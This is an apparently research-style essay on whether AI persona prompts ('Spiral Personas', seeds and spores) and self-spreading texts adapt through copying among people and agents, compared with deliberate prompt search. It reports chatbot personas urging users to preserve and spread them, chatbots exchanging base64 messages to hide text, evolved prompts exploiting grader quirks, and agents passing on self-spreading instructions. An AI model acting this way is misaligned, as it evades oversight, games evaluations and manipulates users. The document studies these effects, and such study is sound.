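| Average time between forwards of an email petition | at most about 2.5 days | Calculated from Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg |
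| Total copies of variants with the most successful phrases, relative to variants without them | 1.8 to 2.9 times | Adamic and colleagues |
| Reduction in prediction error from knowing a song's appeal | 16% to 38% | Salganik and Watts |
| Variation in retweets that is predictable in advance | 34% to 48% in all, under 5% from content | Martin and colleagues |
| Length of the early gain under human ratings | about 500 of 2,513 generations | MacCallum and colleagues |
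| Preference for optimized messages, simulated audience | 50.1% to 57.5% | El and Zou |
| Preference for optimized messages, real people | 56.2% on one task | El and Zou |

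## Have personas and prompts spread by people adapted?

People have been passing persona prompts around forums, and from one AI model to another, since at least early 2025, but nobody has shown that later versions spread better than earlier ones. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez's survey of September 2025, is the fullest record. It describes a sudden wave of similar personas and the texts users shared to elicit them. Lopez did not trace individual texts from user to user, and the personas may resemble each other simply because one model produced most of them.

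### Spiral Personas

Lopez began by asking what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic after talking to them, and found a broader pattern that mostly didn't involve psychosis. Users announced that a chatbot had "awakened", posted long statements in its voice and encouraged other people to awaken theirs. The statements focused on spirals, recursion, consciousness and rights for AI, and often included strings of alchemical symbols. Lopez called these characters Spiral Personas.

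For the survey, Lopez read hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, on Reddit and a few other sites without AI help. Lopez recorded 115 cases and left many more unrecorded. When asked for a total, Lopez guessed between 2,000 and 10,000, with little confidence. Few users had published the conversations behind their posts, so it is usually unclear how much prompting a persona had needed.

A sample of public posts also over-represents personas that lead people to post. *Selection Pressures on LM Personas* gives the example of an imaginary persona named Stella, which believes it is conscious but asks the user to delete the conversation and never mention it. Even if Stella were common, a survey of Reddit would not find it. Nearly all of Lopez's personas encouraged publicity, but because of this bias, that is only weak evidence that publicity helped them spread.

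### The course of 2025

Lopez found almost no cases that fitted the pattern before January 2025, a small number over the next three months and a sharp rise at the start of April. In a typical case, the user reported an awakening in April and introduced the persona on Reddit in May. By June there was a project, such as a new subreddit, a manifesto or a set of prompts for awakening other chatbots. By July the model was writing almost everything the account posted. Activity declined in August.

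Lopez arranged the stages in this timeline partly to tell the story, and says that their length and order varied from case to case. Many personas may never have reached the project stage. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* reports that about 30% of the personas CivAI tracked organized a project of some kind.

The vast majority of cases began with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model had been available since May 2024, so its release cannot explain a rise eleven months later. Lopez suspects that an update on March 27, 2025 caused it. Two other changes that people blamed came after the rise had begun: ChatGPT's memory of past chats on April 10, and a notoriously flattering version of GPT-4o on April 28. If the March update was responsible, the rise began because the model changed, whatever happened to the prompts afterwards.

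### Seeds, spores and moves between models

The seeds in Lopez's survey are usually a paragraph or two long. Users and their chatbots wrote, tested and posted them. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and they produced the right sort of persona about half the time.

A "spore" stores information about one persona so that a user can restore it in a new chat. Most users kept their spores private, though some posted them widely. A private spore can change over many chats without competing for other users' attention, so its survival is little evidence of what makes a text spread.

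Users also moved personas from ChatGPT to other models, often at the chatbot's suggestion. The destinations included Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, according to TechRepublic. These moves show that a text can preserve enough of a character for another model to play it, or at least to play something the user accepts as the same character.

One transcript that Lopez found covers a whole cycle of copying. A user pasted in a seed, a persona appeared at once, and the user began a project that seems to have been meant to spread seeds. The user said this took 24 hours, although the full transcript spans a few weeks. A generation might therefore last from a day to a few weeks, but that range comes from a single case.

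### Reasons to suspect selection

Douglas published *Selection Pressures on LM Personas* on March 28, 2025, according to LessWrong's *LLM Personas*, just before the wave. The post describes a feedback loop. When a persona attracts attention, people post about it. Their posts enter the training data of later models and shape what users expect, and both effects make the persona more likely to appear again. Douglas's example was a group of personas that asked users to help preserve them and tell others about them, and that were unusually likely to call themselves Nova.

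Older personas have reappeared in this way. Douglas notes that Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, is easy to find in Meta's Llama models, and that one Llama model spontaneously took on the name of a chatbot from the 1990s. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) provides 4,536 children's stories that can be used to study such transfers. Twelve models wrote the stories under three system prompts, one of them empty and another the original Sydney prompt.

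A text may not need to be popular to enter a model this way. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how academics invented an eye disease in 2024 and wrote two obviously bogus papers about it, after which chatbots presented it to users as real. Some users in Lopez's survey wrote manifestos specifically to get their ideas into the next models. But reappearing in a new model only shows that a persona has been inherited. The persona has adapted if the versions that reappear are better at getting discussed than the versions that don't.

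Several readers of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* proposed a faster loop that runs through users instead of training. A shared text leads a model to produce a persona, the persona persuades its user to post a similar text, and someone else pastes that text into a model. Texts that complete the loop more often than others become more common. One reader compared these texts to chain letters. Another saw Spiral Personas as a fitter variant of older material, including Sydney, and expected the same elements to recombine in another form if AI companies removed Spiral Personas.

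Seeds meet some of the conditions for natural selection. They differ from one another, and people can copy them exactly. Small differences in wording can also matter. A reader who put together a seed from Lopez's examples found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 played along only if the text told it not to respond until it could "see". Without that line, the model seemed to detect something odd. This was an informal trial, but it shows the sort of difference that selection could act on. Selection also requires some versions to be copied more than others, and nobody has counted how many copies each version of a seed left.

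### Could the same personas keep arising afresh?

If a model already tends towards a character, many people can elicit it without copying one another. A reader of Lopez's post compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion passes on very little information because the other protein could already take that shape. A seed might likewise only trigger a behaviour the model already tended towards. *Persona Parasitology* calls prions arguably a better comparison than viruses.

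A fair amount of evidence supports this view. Lopez thought the main themes had arisen independently in most cases, because users who found "their" insights in other people's posts were upset and assumed theft. TechRepublic reports that Lopez later produced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before the wave. Another reader had posted Llama 2 output with related themes in September 2023.

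Texts that never circulated among these users can also trigger the style. One reader pasted in the output of a program that strings together New Age phrases, and two models replied with more mysticism. When the same reader scrambled passages from two esoteric books word by word, none of the tested models responded that way, so the text apparently has to make at least some sense.

Models can also write seeds from scratch. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B after researchers trained it on a "bliss" persona. Given a neutral opening, such as a headline about a science competition, the model wrote a text about the Spiral that called itself a seed and asked readers to share it. No user had copied or chosen that text. However, the persona training may have taught the model to make such requests, so the example is weak evidence about models without that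 training.

None of this rules out a role for copying. Lopez produced the behaviour in Gemma on purpose, which shows that the model can play the character when someone looks for it. Lopez also wrote in a later comment that no transcript had turned up of GPT-4o raising these themes unprompted, though people often say it did. In the few transcripts in the original survey, the user had often begun with a seed.

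### How many people were copying?

Selection needs several rounds of copying, and the communities Lopez saw seemed too inactive to produce many. Their subreddits had around ten subscribers, posts received one upvote or none, and users rarely wrote about anyone's AI but their own. This was one of Lopez's main reasons for doubting that the personas spread as memes. Summarizing a report by The Verge, *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) likewise says that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement.

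Upvotes are a poor measure of copying, since a person can paste a seed without voting for it. But the average number of new cases per case makes a huge difference. Call it *R*, and suppose that all other cases arise afresh. The share of cases with at least *n* rounds of copying behind them is then *Rⁿ*:

| New cases per case (*R*) | Share with at least one round behind them | Share with at least five rounds | Cases with at least five rounds, out of 10,000 |
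|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.03% | about 3 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | about 310 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 33% | about 3,300 |

Martin and colleagues used an *R* of about 0.2 to reproduce the average spread of links on Twitter. If seeds spread no better than that, even the highest estimate of the number of Spiral Personas would include only a handful that came from five rounds of copying, and selection would have had almost no opportunity to act. With an *R* of 0.8, it would have had plenty. We can't distinguish between these possibilities using Lopez's survey because it doesn't record which cases began with somebody else's seed.

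### Is the process Darwinian at all?

A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* argued that these personas do not evolve by natural selection because they come from training. Training adjusts a model's parameters to predict text or earn rewards, and companies then copy the parameters exactly, so the copies do not vary. This is right about the models, but Douglas's claim is about the text, and users do change prompts as they pass them on, while the model stays the same.

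Another commenter made the more damaging objection that vaguely spiritual language is common in training data and keeps some users fascinated, so a company that trains a model on user approval may teach it to talk that way to people who seem receptive. A kind of selection would then have made the personas appealing, but it would have happened in OpenAI's training process, and seeds and messages between chatbots would have played no real part. This account fits the sudden start in April 2025 better than gradual improvement through copying does.

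A third objection was that an AI system with some idea of what its audience likes can improve a message directly, without waiting for mutation and selection. In Price's equation, such changes belong to the copying term. Douglas replied that direct improvement and selection probably work together, as they do in human culture, where people kept useful ways of preparing food without knowing why they worked. A single model would predict only a small part of what succeeds, so selection would still account for much of the adaptation. Douglas was very unsure of this, and nobody has measured how much either process contributes for seeds.

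### Four predictions for 2026

*Persona Parasitology*, published in February 2026, tried to make the idea testable. Parasites that spread in different ways tend to evolve different levels of harm. One that depends on long contact with its host spreads less if it quickly disables the host, whereas one that can survive outside the host loses less by doing so. Douglas applied this to personas. Those that depend on a long private relationship with a user should become fairly mild, those that spread through public posts could become more harmful, and those that spread through training data could become the most harmful, because the user only has to upload the text once.

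The essay made four predictions from this. No one appears to have published a systematic check of any of them by December 2026, but some evidence bears on each:

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Variants specialize, for instance in Reddit or Discord, or in long relationships or quick spread | No published comparison of variants by route |
| Behaviour such as seeking continuity stays stable while imagery changes | Continuity is a common theme, but the spiral has lasted too |
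| Personas evade countermeasures within months | Early attempts at concealment in 2025, with no before-and-after record |
| Harm divides into very mild and severe cases, with fewer in between | No measurements, and mild cases are the least visible |

Douglas called the first prediction probably the easiest to prove wrong. If the personas in late 2026 still had the same dynamics, imagery and audience, that would be evidence against strong selection. The August 2026 paper *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* describes imagery converging across communities interested in AI sentience, with the spiral as the central image, which somewhat suggests uniformity. But the paper cites Lopez's 2025 post for the spiral and does not compare communities or dates, so it may partly describe the original wave.

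Uniformity would also be ambiguous, because selection makes a population more uniform when one variant does best everywhere and produces specialists only when different variants do best in different places. Douglas also warned that a small number of users and generations might leave too little time for differences to appear. About 42 weeks passed between the essay's publication and early December. For a variant that began at 1% of copies to reach half by then, it would need an advantage of about 12% per generation with one generation a week, or about 39% with one every three weeks. Weaker selection could be occurring without having noticeably changed the overall mix of variants.

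The second prediction has a different weakness. Lopez later commented that a desire for continuity or memory beyond the current chat appears in almost all models, though Lopez was still prompting for it. If models express that desire anyway, its persistence in shared personas isn't evidence of selection. Changes in imagery would be more informative, but the spiral has survived, which counts slightly against the prediction. Douglas allowed for this by suggesting that the spiral might be more than decoration, perhaps because models associate it with recursion and growth.

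Lopez had already seen chatbots exchange messages in base64, a standard encoding that hides text from casual readers but that anyone can decode. Moderators of ordinary subreddits quickly removed Spiral posts, which often prompted users to start their own subreddits. Both forms of evasion appeared within months, but they look like deliberate choices. Selection would be evident if a range of versions were posted before a filter was introduced, and those that happened to get past it then spread.

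Douglas also said that personas using several routes at once would count against the comparison with parasites. Many personas in the 2025 survey used several. The same user and chatbot might post seeds, save spores, run a subreddit and write for future training data. Personas would have had to go from that mixture to specializing in less than a year.

### After GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, then restored it within days after users campaigned for its return. Lopez noticed a cooling that month, though new cases kept appearing. OpenAI later withdrew the model for good, and a commenter on *Persona Parasitology* wrote that this seemed to have stopped new cases from forming at scale.

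Other observations also suggest a decline, but they are rough. A moderator of a Reddit forum on AI safety estimated in 2026, without counting, that submissions of this kind had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Someone who rechecked cases they had been tracking found only about half still active in December 2025, so part of the decline came before the final withdrawal.

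A decline after GPT-4o disappeared would show that the personas depended heavily on that model. It would not settle whether selection had shaped the seeds, because a seed adapted to GPT-4o would also fail without it. But it would be evidence against the more worrying possibility that the seeds were adapting to work on other models. Users had been carrying personas to other models since 2025, so if the seeds had been getting better at working there, the loss of GPT-4o should have mattered less.

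### What would adaptation look like?

The most direct evidence would be a dated family tree of seeds. Researchers would collect as many versions as possible, match each to the most similar earlier one, as Adamic and colleagues did with Facebook posts, and count each version's descendants. Lopez has begun an encrypted archive of spores, which could be a start if it records dates and sources. Because users and models can combine texts, some seeds will have several parents, so parts of the tree would be a network.

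A tree alone would not be enough, because a version can also get more copies by starting early or appearing on a busy forum. The researchers would also have to show early and late versions to similar groups of people, in the same position on the page, and count how many people passed each one on. They would have to run every version on the same model, because a change like the March 2025 update could otherwise make the later versions look better.

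Large improvements would be fairly easy to detect. If 5% of people passed on an early version and 10% passed on a late one, about 430 people per version would give an 80% chance of finding the difference. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6%, still a 20% advantage, would take about 8,200 people per version. That is about 16,400 people in total, more than Lopez's highest guess for the number of cases.

Such a trial would also expose people to texts that may harm some of them. Lopez leaned towards thinking this acceptable with informed consent, but expected the warning to deter or protect most susceptible people. Using simulated users would avoid the harm, but the results would show only what appeals to a model's imitation of a person.

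Ordinary shared prompts, such as a template for summarizing reports, would be safer to study. There seems to be no published record that follows them from user to user and shows how often each revision was later copied. A prompt library that kept every edit and logged every copy could provide one, as long as it sometimes showed the versions in random order to avoid the position effect seen in Music Lab.

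## Is deliberate search an upper bound on undirected adaptation?

The argument that deliberate search is always at least as fast as undirected selection has five premises:

1. Search selects harder than copying does.
2. It measures fitness with less noise.
3. Its rewriting is better aimed.
4. Its generations are shorter.
5. Both processes climb towards the same thing.

If all five conditions hold, undirected selection cannot be faster. If one fails, search may still be faster overall, depending on how much each factor matters.

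One version of the bound is true almost by definition, because someone who controlled a whole forum, with the same members, models and time, could match its progress by leaving the members alone. The more useful claim is that copying can't adapt prompts faster than the searches people have actually run, such as GEPA, which used a few hundred to a few thousand rollouts.

### Stronger selection against more variants

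A search program can discard everything except its best prompt after one round, but people copying prompts rarely eliminate the weaker ones that quickly. A variant that people copy 20% more often than its rival takes 25 generations to grow from 1% to 50% of copies.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate the effect of such slowness in a simple model. In each generation, one of two actions succeeds at random. The chance that it is the first action suddenly rises from 40% to 60%, when only one member of the population in 10,000 already behaves in a way that suits the new odds. With selection alone, the population takes about 145 generations to recover 99% of the growth it lost. It takes 22 generations if members also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on the result, and 6.2 if they try one new variant before learning.

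The well-adapted minority takes about 114 of the 145 generations to make up half the population, because it grows only about 8% faster per generation than everyone else. The ranking also depends on assuming that all learning and every new variant move in the right direction, which is not true of prompt rewrites. A forum where users repair failing prompts is closer to the 22-generation case than to the 145-generation one.

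In Lo and Zhao's model, trying more variants at once helps less and less. This limits the advantage that the more than a billion people who use AI might have over a program from trying far more variants at once. Trying two per generation shortens the 6.2 generations to 4.9, and trying ten shortens them to 3.9. Since one attempt in this example closes at most half the gap, even an unlimited number per generation would not quite double the long-run rate. Programs can also work in parallel. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In that work, roughly 10,000 agents searched for about 88 hours.

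The objection is stronger for rare discoveries. Suppose one rewrite in 10,000 leads people to copy a prompt 20% more often. A search that tries 126 texts, like those run on agents, has about a 1% chance of finding such a rewrite. A community that makes 100,000 altered copies will produce about ten. If the number of times each prompt is copied follows a Poisson distribution, at least one of the ten will almost certainly survive. If copying is much more uneven, with a variance of 100, that chance falls to about 4%. A community can therefore find a variant that a search misses, even if it may later lose it, so a search does not set an upper limit on how good a prompt might eventually become.

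### How noisy is a search?

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan et al., 2026) tested seven programs that evolve prompts or other text and code that guide AI agents. One experiment used Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. It compared how several selection rules chose among 100 candidate sets of instructions with how those candidates did in further runs. Given two runs of each candidate, GEPA's rule picked the better of two candidates 48.6% of the time, which is about chance. Language models acting as judges did no better. Having 100 candidates instead of one hardly helped.

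In full searches on the same benchmark, the scores the programs recorded rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When Zeng and colleagues retested every version with eight runs per task instead of one, the change was between −3.2 and +0.4 points, so the programs had been selecting versions that scored well by chance.

If the answers on the three tasks in GEPA's first test are independent, a revision that raises the true success rate from 50% to 55% would pass 39% of the time, and one that lowers it from 55% to 50% would pass 30% of the time.

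Testing each edit on more games should help GEPA reject harmful ones. In *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026), some edits broke a file that agents needed for their tools, which lowered their success rate by about 13 points. With three test games per decision, GEPA's rule accepted 4 of 9 such edits and 36 of 87 that left the file intact. With ten games, it accepted none of 12 harmful edits and 29 of 74 others. The ten-game difference is in the expected direction but is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

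A search therefore has low noise only if someone funds enough trials, while a crowd produces trials for free. If 1,000 users each tried two prompts once, one with a 50% success rate and one with 55%, and pooled their results, the better prompt would score higher about 99% of the time. But forum users seldom pool results and mostly follow popular posts and accounts. A well-funded search is probably less noisy than a forum, but a poorly funded one might not be. On Terminal-Bench, where the search's real gains were about zero, any real improvement through copying would have beaten it.

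### Does search rewrite better?

GEPA's rewriting model reads transcripts of failures, which someone who merely rewords a prompt does not have. But many people now ask a chatbot to improve their prompts, which applies the same mutation operator outside the laboratory. The failed answer is often in the same conversation, so the chatbot can use it too.

The chatbot improves the prompt for one user's job and usually gets no information about whether anyone reposted it. In the experiments on agents, by contrast, the search gave transcripts of attempts to spread the text to its rewriting model. Better-aimed rewriting is therefore a real advantage when the goal is to spread, but a much smaller one when the goal is to get a job done.

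Prompts can adapt even through blind rewriting if selection is strict. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for any answer and was fined 500 for a wrong one, so three wrong answers in a row bankrupted a new agent. A bankrupt agent's replacement received a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The rewriting model was told only to vary the prompt, and neither it nor the agents received the payment rule or any results.

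Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% with about 19 replacements per run, fewer than one per agent, and 500 answers in total. In Han and Kim's study, GEPA made a large gain on HotpotQA with a similar budget, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

Some of the gain may have come from the rewriting itself. In a control condition, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random each round and copied random survivors, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, and the control also rewrote prompts almost three times as often. But the rise suggests the rewriting model tends to add advice about working carefully, which happens to help with arithmetic.

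A second market gives cleaner evidence of selection. It charged agents for every token they wrote and did not fine them for mistakes. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160. Answers in the control condition had tended to get longer, so selection outweighed the rewriting model's bias toward longer answers.

These markets fall between deliberate search and undirected adaptation. No program was designed to improve the prompts, but researchers chose a payment rule that applied equally to every agent, and no forum has such a rule. The prompts could also be improved easily on this task by telling the model to work step by step. GEPA might have found that instruction in one revision, but nobody has run the comparison.

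Deliberate search can even be at a disadvantage. Papadopoulos and colleagues used Kimi K2.5 to write their self-spreading texts because Claude models refused. The agents that later passed the texts on changed them without being asked. Successful variants credited a named agent with introducing the text, listed its previous carriers, or softened "Execute immediately" to a request that applied only if a tool was missing.

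Some people who spread prompts study what gets shared. Someone who posts three versions of a prompt and reuses the wording that gets the most reposts is running a small deliberate search, with real copying as the score. Prompts evolved by programs can also end up on forums. The bound can therefore only apply to the changes on a forum that nobody directs.

A failed search is even weaker evidence. The search against warned agents found nothing that spread, but Papadopoulos and colleagues note that their method was unlikely to write subtle texts that spread without an explicit instruction. A search can also produce a good text and fail to select it. Zeng and colleagues estimate that in one pool of 100 candidates, the best for each task were better by about three points more than luck would explain. The selection rules that did no better than chance were applied to a separate pool, which also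 contained better candidates that they missed. A failed search is therefore evidence only about what that method can do with that budget, and other methods or a crowd might still succeed.

### Are the generations of a search shorter?

When fitness is a test score, deliberate search clearly sets an upper bound on the speed of undirected adaptation. A whole GEPA search can take minutes, while a user may wait days before passing a prompt on.

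Deliberate search can lose its advantage when fitness is measured by how well a text spreads, because the search has to wait for the text to spread. The search on chains of agents scored each text over two hops, so one generation took at least as long as two hops plus the rewriting. When agents simply pass a text on, a generation takes only one hop. A program that scored prompts by how often real people reposted them would also have to wait for those people.

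A simulated audience like El and Zou's avoids waiting for real people, but the search then optimizes for the simulation. El and Zou checked their simulation against real people only on sales pitches, which resemble shared prompts less than social media posts do. It is easy to design a search with either short generations or the right target, but having both requires a fast score that predicts copying.

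### Do both processes have the same target?

The weakest premise is that test accuracy and being copied are the same target. Pilgrim and colleagues' two markets used the same model, original prompt and rewriting instruction, but accuracy ended at 94% in one and 10% in the other because the markets rewarded different things. We could not have used the speed at which a search raises accuracy to bound how fast accuracy could fall in a market that charged for tokens.

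Even a test score may not measure what its designers wanted. Zeng and colleagues examined large reported gains on 12 benchmarks, including those of prompts released with GEPA. For each gain, they added to the original prompt only the one-sentence rule that seemed most responsible. This rule often just specified the answer format that the grader accepted, yet it recovered a median of 90% of the gain. After they repaired the graders that allowed such shortcuts, the median gain of the evolved prompts fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Some of the fastest recorded improvements may therefore reflect how quickly a program can learn a grader's quirks, and few people would copy a prompt because it exploits those quirks.

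A slightly wrong target does less damage at first. In Lo and Zhao's example, the best behaviour is to choose the first action 60% of the time. By their formula, a search that aims for 55% soon recovers about 94% of the lost growth, then stops improving. Selection on actual offspring would eventually recover the rest, but the well-adapted minority would have an advantage of only about 0.5% per generation. It would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population, so a search with nearly the right target could stay ahead for a very long time. A search would have no such lead if its test scores were unrelated to copying.

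Each new model version changes what prompts have to adapt to, whether they come from search or undirected adaptation. This mostly favours search, because a program can be rerun within hours, while new variants have to spread through a forum from the start. If a company replaces a model after six months, a variant with one generation a week needs an advantage of about 19% per generation to grow from 1% to half before the replacement. With one generation a day, it needs 2.6%. Douglas suggests in *Persona Parasitology* that frequent replacement might favour texts that work on many models, or might wipe out many lines of descent.

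A new model can also suddenly make an old prompt far more effective, as may have happened with GPT-4o in March 2025. Evidence that selection is slow cannot rule out such a jump.

### Comparing the three cases

The table combines the earlier measurements with those from the simulated market. "Chain" means the 20-hop experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

| Quantity | Program | Agents | People |
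|---|---|---|---|
| Variants per generation | 1 to 25 new prompts (measured) | 0.74 new prompts per round among 20 agents in the accuracy market (measured) | Unknown |
| Trials per variant | 3 at first in GEPA, then a full validation set (measured) | About 13 in the accuracy market, about 2 per carrier in the chain (estimated) | Unknown |
| Fidelity | Exact for stored prompts (measured) | For two of four texts in the chain, most survivors unchanged after 20 hops (measured) | About 89% exact when pasted (estimated from one Facebook message) |
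| Noise | GEPA's rule picked the better of two candidates 49% of the time on Terminal-Bench (measured) | Standard error of about 11 points for an infection rate based on 20 encounters (estimated) | Content explains under 5% of the variation in sharing (estimated from links on Twitter) |
| Generation time | Minutes (estimated from whole searches) | Minutes (estimated) | A day to a few weeks (estimated) |
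| Observed gain | 20 points on HotpotQA, about none on Terminal-Bench (measured) | 57 points of accuracy in the market, higher infection rates for some variants of two texts in the chain (measured) | Unknown |

None of the entries for people comes from measuring shared prompts, so any estimate of how quickly those prompts adapt depends on assumptions.

### How long might adaptation take among people?

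The searches on chains of agents usually ran for up to 14 generations. If people were copying prompts instead, and each generation took between a day and a week, 14 generations would take between two and 14 weeks. This assumes that people's copying selects as hard as those searches did and that useful variants are always available.

Selection among people is probably weaker. The other rows below show how long one better variant would need to grow from 1% of copies to half, assuming perfect copying and a constant advantage:

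| Strength of selection | Generations | At one day each | At one week each |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as in the search | 14 | 2 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 20% advantage | 25 | 3.6 weeks | 25 weeks |
| 1% advantage | 460 | 15 months | almost 9 years |

The first row covers a series of improvements, while each of the others covers only one. If a search had combined five improvements, and each gave a 20% advantage but began to spread only when the previous one had reached half of all copies, copying would need 125 generations, or between four months and 2.4 years. It could take less time if the improvements spread at the same time, especially if users combined them in one prompt.

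Among people, the wait depends most on the strength of selection. Weakening selection from its strength in the search to a 1% advantage makes the wait 33 times as long. Lengthening a generation from a day to a week makes it seven times as long, and starting from one copy in a million instead of one in a hundred triples it.

Copying errors could prevent the takeover. When the advantage is 1%, losing the working part in 1% of copies is enough to stop the spread. The estimate of almost nine years therefore assumes nearly perfect copying.

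Generation time matters more if agents do the copying. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' simulated social network, agents visited every two hours. At one generation per visit, 25 generations take about two days and 460 take a little over five weeks. That is 84 times as fast as weekly copying, although no text in that simulation produced a second infection without help from a script.

### Per generation, per trial or per month?

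Per generation, deliberate search sets an upper bound on how fast a known improvement spreads, provided that the search has the right target and runs enough tests to identify the improvement. A program can replace every other prompt with the best one in a single step, which copying almost never does. The bound does not apply to how fast improvements are discovered, because one generation on a large forum may include thousands of edits, while a step of GEPA includes one.

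The case for an upper bound is stronger per trial. A program needs about 3,100 answers in total to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a prompt with a 55% success rate from one with a 50% rate. In the earlier example of a community where everyone tries two prompts per round, the better prompt took 94 rounds to grow from 1% to half. With 10,000 users, that is about 1.9 million answers, roughly 600 times as many as the program needs. That ratio may not be typical, since the simulated market achieved a large gain with only 500 answers. The market was small, and its agents accumulated results for as long as they survived, so few trials were wasted.

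Per calendar month, the bound is plausible for people but has little support for agents. A search takes minutes or hours, while the fastest estimate for people is two weeks, so search is much faster if it has a quick score that predicts what people will copy. Agents, however, can pass texts on as quickly as a program can test them. Lo and Zhao point out that extra variants lengthen a generation when a system tests them one after another, but need not when it tests them in parallel. A large network of agents tests variants in parallel just by running, whereas a search program needs someone to pay for the extra computing. On Moltbook, the texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues examined spread slowly or not at all because few agents passed them on, but more agents could start doing so without any improvement in search.
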